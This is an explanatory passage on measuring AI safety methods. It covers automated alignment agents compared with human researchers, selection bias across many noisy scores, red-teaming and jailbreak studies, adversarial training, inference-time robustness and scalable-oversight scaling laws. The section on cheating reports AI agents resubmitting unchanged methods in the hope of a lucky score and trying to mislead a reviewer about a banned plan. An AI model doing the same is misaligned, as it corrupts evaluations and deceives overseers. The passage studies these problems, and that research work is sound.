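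### The share of the gap closed

Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks, on which a perfect score is 1. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the gap to perfection that training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.9, it has closed 75 percent of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent can't score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and if any share is zero or negative, the overall score is zero.

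The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea.

| Failure | Agent methods | Agents' best | Human ideas | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 5 | 0% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 6 | 68% |
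| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | 3 | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 4 | 0% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 1 | 23% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 4 | 12% |

The last column includes some ideas that failed the capability check and would officially score zero.

### 163 attempts against six

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, says that agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap and humans closed 20 percent. The 85 percent is the average of the best results from several runs, while the 20 percent is the average of all six human ideas. Comparing the best results from each group, as in the table, reduces the agents' lead from 65 percentage points to 14.

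Even in that comparison, the agents had 163 attempts and the humans had six. If every run used its full half hour, training took about 82 GPU-hours for the agents' deception methods and 9 for the six human ideas, counting three runs with different seeds for each idea. The total budgets therefore differ ninefold, although the budget per method is equal.

Feedback may matter more than the number of attempts. After each round, an agent could see which benchmark was lowering its score and whether the method had passed the capability check. A human idea that was slightly too aggressive failed the check, and its author had no chance to weaken it. One that helped on three benchmarks but had no effect on the fourth scored zero. The zeros for reward hacking and social bias therefore don't show that those ideas were useless. The imbalance is the reverse of the one in the counting study, where the baseline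 got most of the tuning.

The deception methods suggest how much refinement contributed. The best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked neutrally. The agent's version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting everything. A human researcher with 48 hours of test results might have found the same refinement.

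The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. For deception they took 9.7 hours, or about 48 hours of work across five agents. The six human ideas had also taken up to 48 hours in total, so by this measure the two sides had spent similar amounts of time by that point, though the agents had spent theirs running experiments. Agent time cost about $4 an hour, excluding the training hardware, compared with $150 for a human.

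Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't iterate. They did run one test in which human ideas and the agents' own ideas got equal search. In 30 new runs, the agents started from a human idea and could change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally. On jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made the early search more varied, but the variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

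These results are consistent with the agents' lead coming mostly from iteration rather than from better starting ideas. They don't show that human guidance is worthless, since both groups of agents had read the same human-written literature. To separate the effect of the researcher from the effect of iteration, the study would need two more conditions, one with humans who can run and revise experiments and one with agents that submit a single untested idea.

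### The highest of 150 noisy scores

A large search also inflates the winning score, because the winner is partly the method that got lucky. Suppose a team tests n equally good methods, and each score equals the true value plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score is expected to exceed the truth by σ times

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative probability and the integral runs over all x. This is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. It is 0 for one method, 1.3 for six, 1.9 for 20 and about 2.6 for 150.

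To convert this into points, suppose four benchmarks of 200 questions each measure a failure, and training raises the model's score from 50 to 75 percent on all of them. Each benchmark's closed share is then 50 percent, with a standard error of about 6 points, or about 3 points for the geometric mean of the four. The best of 150 such methods would score about 58 percent on average, 8 points above its true value. The inflation would be smaller if testing every method on the same questions made their errors similar, and larger if training seeds added noise.

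Real methods also differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. If their true values are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the expected excess becomes

2.6 · σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With σ at 3 points and τ at 10, this is a little over 2 points. When methods really differ, a high score is more likely to come from a good method than from luck.

Inflation of 2 to 8 points is far too small to explain the agents' leads of more than 50 points on reward hacking, prompt injection, jailbreaks and social bias. It matters more for deception, sycophancy and power seeking, where the leads are 14 to 18 points. The human scores are less inflated because they are the best of at most seven ideas, each trained three times. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' number is biased upwards.

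### Which tests escape the selection

A test escapes this bias if nobody used its results to choose the method.

| Result | How the method was chosen | Inflated by selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | Highest score on the same benchmarks | Yes |
| Lead over human ideas | Highest score on the same benchmarks | Yes |
| Hidden benchmark, top method | Scored benchmarks only | No |
| Hidden benchmark, method picked for further tests | Best hidden score among the leading methods | Slightly |
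| Hidden benchmark, larger model | Same as the row above | Possibly, since the questions are the same |
| Petri audit | Scored and hidden benchmarks | No |

The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If training had no effect and each comparison were a coin flip, that would happen about one time in a thousand. The gains also held when the team applied the selected methods to larger models, going from 2 to 9 billion parameters for deception and from 3 to 14 billion for power seeking. For power seeking, the larger model also came from a different developer.

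The hidden benchmarks vary in difficulty, though. For power seeking, the hidden test used new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising. For prompt injection, the agents optimised text-based attacks, while the hidden test, InjecAgent, involved a model using tools.

A method can score well on a hidden test and still be narrow. In one experiment, agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 69 percent on InjecAgent, according to a figure in the first version of the paper. But on two other prompt-injection tests, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other, which a check on InjecAgent alone would have missed.

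Random noise doesn't fully explain this failure, since the agents had found something that really worked on one benchmark but not on others. Three teams that each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero. Repeating the measurement with new seeds would average out the luck in a score but would not reveal this kind of overfitting, so a study also needs to test on different benchmarks.

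Petri provides the cleanest test in the main experiments. In this open-source tool, one model invents conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from several positions on the leaderboard:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
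| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winners were clearly safer than the untrained models, so selection alone doesn't explain the basic result. But they did little or no better than middling methods. The second half of the score gains may have come largely from luck and benchmark-specific improvements, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations.

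A large search also makes checks on side effects less reliable. In a separate week-long run, agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model to improve on ten safety measures at once. The highest-scoring of 340 submissions reached 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored 21.6, and the lower end of its margin of error for refusals was exactly at the limit. With hundreds of submissions, the winner is likely to be one whose measured side effects were low by chance. The developer should therefore measure the winner's side effects again on new prompts.

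### Resubmitting in the hope of a lucky score

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used Claude models to search the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating. They confirmed and excluded 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases fell into more than one category.

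Submitting the same model ten times, with independent noise in each score, would raise the expected best score by 1.5 standard deviations of that noise. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that was already good. No cheating attempt became a reported method, so the cheating that the monitor caught doesn't explain the results. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning.

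Excluding these runs doesn't remove the selection effect, however. An agent that honestly tests ten trivial variations of a method benefits from noise almost as much as one that resubmits the same method ten times. The rules can forbid resubmission but not small variations, which are a normal part of research. A better remedy is to retrain the top few methods with new seeds, score them on new questions and report only those scores.

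All these checks need benchmarks that measure the right thing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks without such benchmarks, where people can misjudge the work and miss errors. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to that kind of research.

### 2,400 examples and a released model

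In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 data sets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. Anthropic describes the new data as "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure.

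That ratio overstates the effect of the 2,400 examples. The early version had already been through supervised training that included alignment data, so the examples completed an improvement that began with other data. The ratio also leaves out the rejected data sets. And Anthropic's production training has to cover many problems besides these ten, so much of its data could not have improved this score.

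The 65 percent is also the best score the team got from more than 50 attempts. In those attempts the agent optimised directly for Petri, which the main experiments had kept as an untouched test. If the attempts were equally good, we would expect the best score to exceed its true value by about 2.3 standard deviations. The study didn't test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

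The comparison lacks a baseline trained on a small sample of Anthropic's own data. If the company trained the same early version on 2,400 examples from its production set, chosen to address the same ten failures, and tested both models on a new audit, it could tell whether the agent had written unusually good data or whether the first few thousand examples always produce most of the improvement.

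## Comparing safety methods along scaling curves

Researchers often compare safety methods on small models, while developers deploy large ones. The method that works best at one size may do worse than another at ten times that size, so some studies repeat the comparison at several sizes or budgets. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) compared four versions of Anthropic's early language models, each at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

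### Four methods at three sizes

Each size came in four versions:

1. The plain model had a prompt with one example conversation, just enough to make it act as a chat assistant.
2. The prompted model used the 14-conversation prompt from Askell and colleagues, either directly or through context distillation.
3. The best-of-16 version sampled 16 responses from the prompted model and kept those that a reward model scored as least harmful. (Ganguli and colleagues call this rejection sampling, but it involves no fine-tuning.)
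4. The RLHF version was the prompted model after reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model behave badly. The team paid 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts without knowing which version of the model they were attacking. After each message, the attacker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, then at the end rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. The team also used a reward model to score each conversation by its most harmful response.

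Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, later sorted the conversations by the reward model's score and counted how many from each version were in the most and least harmful fifths. Dividing those counts by the number of attempts on each version gives the rates below. If the four versions were equally safe, every rate would be about 20 percent.

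| Version (all sizes together) | Attempts | In the most harmful fifth | In the least harmful fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,152 | 27.2% | 7.0% |
| Prompted | 21,957 | 28.3% | 6.3% |
| RLHF | 7,871 | 2.0% | 45.5% |
| Best-of-16 | 3,981 | 0.6% | 62.0% |

Best-of-16 was the hardest version to attack, and the prompt made almost no difference. The same prompt had reduced toxic text in earlier tests, but Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed list of inputs in those tests was less adversarial than a person in conversation.

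These pooled rates don't separate results by model size, and they weight the sizes unequally. The largest model accounts for 81 percent of the attempts on the prompted version but only 27 percent of those on the plain version. When the team compared average scores at each size, only the RLHF models improved clearly with size. The other three versions stayed roughly level, and at 52 billion parameters RLHF had caught up with best-of-16.

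A study of only the smallest models would have found best-of-16 ahead of RLHF, while a study of only the largest would have found them tied. The largest size was also the only one at which the prompted model was more harmful than the plain one. The choice between best-of-16 and RLHF also depends on inference compute. To show an attacker two responses, best-of-16 generates 16 and scores them all with a reward model as large as the language model, while the RLHF version generates two. This extra compute led to a better score with the small models but made no measurable difference with the largest.

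RLHF's improvement with size appeared only in the reward model's score, which RLHF trains a model to raise. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version, so some of the improvement could be over-optimisation of the reward model's score. But the ratings are noisy too, because people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Agreement between the attacker and three reviewers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Neither measure penalises unhelpfulness, and the team noticed that the best-of-16 models often stayed harmless by being evasive.

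The reward model also changed along the curve, because the team always paired a language model with a reward model of the same size. The larger RLHF models therefore had a better reward model as well as more parameters. Training a 2.7-billion-parameter model against the 52-billion-parameter reward model would separate the two effects. The same problem arose in midtraining, where larger models seemed to generalise better partly because they had been given more documents.

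Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that three sizes are too few to identify a clear trend. If a version's three scores differed only by chance, they would still improve with each increase in size one time in six. With four versions, there is a 52 percent chance that at least one would do so. Each RLHF model faced more than 2,000 attempts, so variation between training runs is a bigger worry than sampling error.

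### When two curves cross

A scaling curve plots performance against compute, data or model size. Suppose that two safety methods have the following rates of harmful responses, in percent, where C is training compute in multiples of the smallest run. (The numbers are invented.)

Method A: 20 · C^(−0.1)

Method B: 24 · C^(−0.2)

The first number in each formula is the rate at C = 1, and the exponent sets how fast the rate falls. Doubling compute removes about 7 percent of the remaining harmful responses with method A and 13 percent with method B. The curves cross where the two rates are equal, so C^0.1 = 24/20 = 1.2, and C = 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2.

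| Compute, C | Method A | Method B | B's advantage at equal compute | Compute A needs to match B, divided by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 24.0% | −4.0 points | 0.16 |
| 6.2 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 15.9% | 15.1% | +0.7 points | 1.6 |
| 100 | 12.6% | 9.6% | +3.1 points | 16 |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 6.0% | +4.0 points | 160 |

A researcher who tests both methods at C = 1 would choose A, and a developer who then trains with A at C = 100 would get 12.6 percent harmful responses instead of the 9.6 percent the other method would give. The measurements at C = 1 would be correct, so running more seeds there would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong choice for the larger model.

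The last two columns compare the same pair of curves in two ways. The vertical comparison fixes compute and gives the difference in the rate of harm, which is more useful to a developer with a set budget. The horizontal comparison fixes the rate of harm and gives the difference in compute. At C = 100, B is 3.1 points better, and A would need 16 times as much compute to match it. The 16-fold difference sounds far more impressive only because A's curve is so flat that even a small reduction in harm takes a very large increase in compute.

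### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the horizontal reading into a general measure. They wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as prompting, tool use and fine-tuning, although researchers had tested these on different benchmarks with different scales. The compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

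1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance without the technique.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute and with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with the technique performs as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated it for a range of published techniques, mostly as lower bounds:

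| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (SFT and RLHF) | Following instructions | More than 3,900 | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | Many standard language benchmarks | None | Unchanged |
| WebGPT's web browsing | Answering questions | More than 13 | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained verifier | Maths | More than 26 | 200 times |

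The two InstructGPT rows show why a gain applies only to a particular test. Extra pretraining tends to improve a model at most things, whereas a technique may help with only one. The measure also counts only training compute, so the verifier's gain of 26 doesn't account for a 200-fold increase in the compute used for each answer.

The estimates are also confounded. Davidson and colleagues relied on published scores rather than running experiments, so they often looked for a smaller model with the technique that outscored a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so they put the gain from tool use at more than 20-fold. But the models came from different developers and differed in more than tool use. The team has little confidence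 in any single estimate but more in the overall pattern.

Compute-equivalent gain works for safety methods only if the baseline improves with compute. Ganguli and colleagues' plain models were about as easy to attack at 52 billion parameters as at 2.7 billion. On that trend, no amount of extra compute would make a plain model match RLHF, so the gain has no finite value and only the vertical reading is usable. The measure is more informative when a safety score rises steeply with capability, as TruthfulQA's did. A gain of 2 would then mean that the safety method improved the score as much as doubling the training compute would have.

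Methods for finding failures can also be compared horizontally, by how much compute each needs to reach the same success rate. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, found that an automated alignment-testing method that learned from its earlier attempts needed 2.2 times less compute than independent attempts to reach an 80 percent chance of success.

### Ceilings and efficiency in reinforcement learning

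The curves in the invented example fall forever, but performance on a real task eventually levels off. A method can therefore be better in two ways, by reaching a higher final level or by reaching the same level sooner. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tried to measure these separately. They trained models on maths problems, mostly with 8 billion parameters, and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours. To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve for the pass rate, R:

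R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A change to the training recipe that raises A makes the final model better, while one that only lowers C_mid or raises B lets the model approach the same ceiling with less compute.

Several changes that looked harmful early on raised the performance ceiling. Runs with small batches of problems led at first, but runs with larger batches later overtook them. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but improved the final result. Other popular changes, such as different ways of normalising the rewards, mainly affected efficiency. A short comparison can't distinguish changes that raise the ceiling from those that mainly affect efficiency, because it shows only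 which run is ahead when training stops.

The study also includes an ablation whose result depended on the rest of the recipe. Adding higher-precision calculation of the network's final layer to an early recipe raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the finished recipe, which used a different training objective, made little difference. The team kept it anyway, partly because it still helped a larger model.

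Khatri and colleagues repeated the finished recipe three times to see how much the fitted curve varied, and estimated a margin of error of ±0.02 on its ceiling. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run also closely matched the next 50,000.

That is only a doubling of compute, and longer forecasts are much riskier. While C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) · (C/C_mid)^B

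The early data can then be used to estimate (A − R₀)/C_mid^B, but not A and C_mid separately. For example, suppose two invented runs both start at 20 percent with B = 1, but one has a ceiling of 60 percent and a midpoint of 40, while the other has a ceiling of 100 percent and a midpoint of 80. At C = 4, their pass rates are 23.6 and 23.8 percent, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect. At C = 400, they are 56 and 87 percent.

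Most training runs end before performance levels off, so some researchers use a simpler law with no ceiling, in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), this law and one with a ceiling both fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a method has a high ceiling, or any ceiling. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, and varied more in coding and planning.

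### Model size and adversarial training

Measuring robustness to attack adds a second compute budget, because the attacker can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues studied both sides, using models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests involved classifying text, for example as spam or not spam, while an automated attack added text meant to cause a mistake. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack. This removed an important confound, since a weak model also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

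Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, they succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one about 50 times smaller. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks could have concluded that size makes models safer or that it makes them more vulnerable, depending on the task.

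The team then used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the model and trains it on the results. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more total compute, because each round used more. Larger models are therefore more robust than smaller ones at equal numbers of training examples, but less robust at equal compute.

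Howe and colleagues held the attack success rate at 2 percent and measured how much compute the attacker needed as the defender used more. On logarithmic axes the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep up by increasing compute by a smaller factor than the defender did. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. Larger models shifted the curve in the defender's favour. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it, but that extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

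*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applied the horizontal reading to jailbreaks by measuring the compute an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. In one 8-billion-parameter model tracked through training, the least compute-intensive of three attacks needed 5.7 times as much compute after SFT as it had against the base model. It needed 4.4 times as much after DPO, and only 2.8 times as much after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Comparing only the base and final models would have credited the whole pipeline with a 2.8-fold gain and missed that the later stages had undone part of the larger gain from SFT.

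The results on model size need more care to interpret. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute for the most compute-intensive attack 20-fold. But that attack runs the target model many times, and each run takes roughly 14 times as much compute on a model with 14 times the parameters. Much of the apparent robustness could therefore come from measuring attacks by compute. For the least compute-intensive attack, compute rose only 2.8-fold, and the attack still succeeded on 94 percent of requests within ten attempts.

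The choice of attack can determine whether safety training appears to help or hurt. In one comparison, training a 4-billion-parameter model for safety with reinforcement learning cut one attack's success rate within ten attempts from 98 to 75 percent but raised another's from 36 to 67 percent.

### More reasoning at inference

A developer can also let a trained model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied both the attacker's resources and how much the model reasoned, without training the model against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a planted instruction to give a wrong result, attacks usually succeeded less often as the model reasoned more, and in many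 cases the success rate approached zero.

There were two exceptions. In some settings, attacks initially succeeded more often as the model reasoned more, because a model needs some reasoning to carry out what the attacker wants. Comparing only the two lowest budgets would have led to the wrong conclusion. The other exception was requests for harmful information, where even people disagree about what breaks the rules. Extra reasoning can help a model apply a rule but doesn't settle what an ambiguous rule means, and attackers could find wordings that kept working however long the model reasoned.

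In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models, forcing each to reason for a set number of tokens between 100 and 16,000. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35 percent of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75 percent with the longest. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their prompt, which told the model not to follow instructions in the data. The gain thus comes from the prompt and the extra reasoning together. Testing the shortest and longest reasoning without that instruction in the prompt would show what reasoning contributes by itself.

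Zaremba and colleagues had counted failures only in the final answer, which is reasonable if the reasoning is hidden from everyone else. When Wu and colleagues counted failures in the reasoning instead, robustness fell with longer reasoning rather than rising. Another model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90 percent robust with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20 percent with 16,000.

Part of this decline follows from the length of the text. If every token has a small, independent probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one such token in L tokens is

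1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has the same independent 0.0001 probability of a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 1 percent over 100 tokens and 80 percent over 16,000. Whether the extra tokens matter depends on the attack. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but a harmful instruction that the model reasons about and doesn't follow may do no damage.

The benefit of inference compute also depends on earlier training. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), one model that processes images gained little robustness from extra reasoning until the researchers made its image-processing component more robust. After that, a similar increase in reasoning helped significantly. A curve for inference compute on one model can't be applied to a model trained differently.

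### Oversight as models improve

Oversight methods raise the same problem in a harder form, because both the supervisor and the model under supervision improve over time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between the two. They gave each player an Elo rating, the system used in chess. If the supervisor's rating in the game is G and its opponent's is H, the supervisor wins with probability

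1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The supervisor wins half the time when the two sides have equal ratings, and 9 percent of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues modelled how each side's rating in a particular game depends on its general capability. In their model, the rating is flat while a player is too weak to play at all, then rises linearly with general capability, and flattens again once the player has mastered the game.

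The slopes of the two lines matter as much as the gap in capability. As an invented example, suppose the players start with equal game ratings, and every 100 points of general capability add 100 points to the opponent's rating but 50 to the supervisor's. If both gain 200 points of general capability, the supervisor falls 100 rating points behind and wins 36 percent of the time instead of 50. After another 200 points each, it wins 24 percent. The gap in general capability has not changed, so an oversight method that works on today's pair of models could fail on a later pair with the same gap.

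The team used its fitted curves to study a proposed remedy, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. For a total gap of 400 points in general capability, it estimated that this would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, 13.5 percent in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0 percent in finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4 percent in a war-game scenario. The games involve different tasks, so the debate figure doesn't establish that debate is the best of the four oversight methods. The estimates also rest on differences between released models, which vary in training as well as capability.

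### Cost, tuning and extrapolation

A scaling comparison needs many training runs, but most of the compute goes into the largest ones. Suppose a researcher tests two methods at 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of compute per run, with three seeds and five learning rates in every case. The 120 runs use 2,550 units of compute, 1,920 of them at the largest scale. Adding the three smaller scales to a properly tuned comparison at 64 units increases the total compute by about a third. In a study by Khatri and colleagues, a single ablation run took up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and most researchers lack the compute for even one point per method at that scale.

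Tuning both methods at the smallest scale and keeping those settings saves compute but can distort the scaling curves, because the best settings change with scale, as batch sizes did in the reinforcement-learning study. If method A's settings still suit a large model and method B's don't, B's curve will flatten, and the researcher may blame the method rather than the settings. Tuning at two or three of the smaller scales would at least show which way the best settings are moving.

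The exponents are also uncertain when they are fitted to few points. If the researcher has runs only at C = 1 and C = 4 for the invented curves of methods A and B, with about 1,600 test prompts per run, each measured rate has a standard error of roughly 5 percent of its value. The two exponents differ by 0.1, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so the data are compatible with curves that never cross. If the true difference were 0.05, the crossing would move from 6.2 to 38 times the smallest run. Variation between training seeds would add to this uncertainty.

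When a safety method works well, harmful responses become rare, which makes its scaling curve even harder to estimate. At a true rate of 1 percent, a test with 1,000 prompts yields about ten harmful responses, with a standard error of about three. An error of that size can considerably change the curve's slope at the scale the developer cares about.

A researcher can check a forecast by predicting the largest run's result from smaller runs and publishing the prediction before starting the largest run. Khatri and colleagues came close to this when they compared forecast and result over a doubling of compute. A safety researcher would need to run this check for both methods, since the developer's choice depends on the difference between them.
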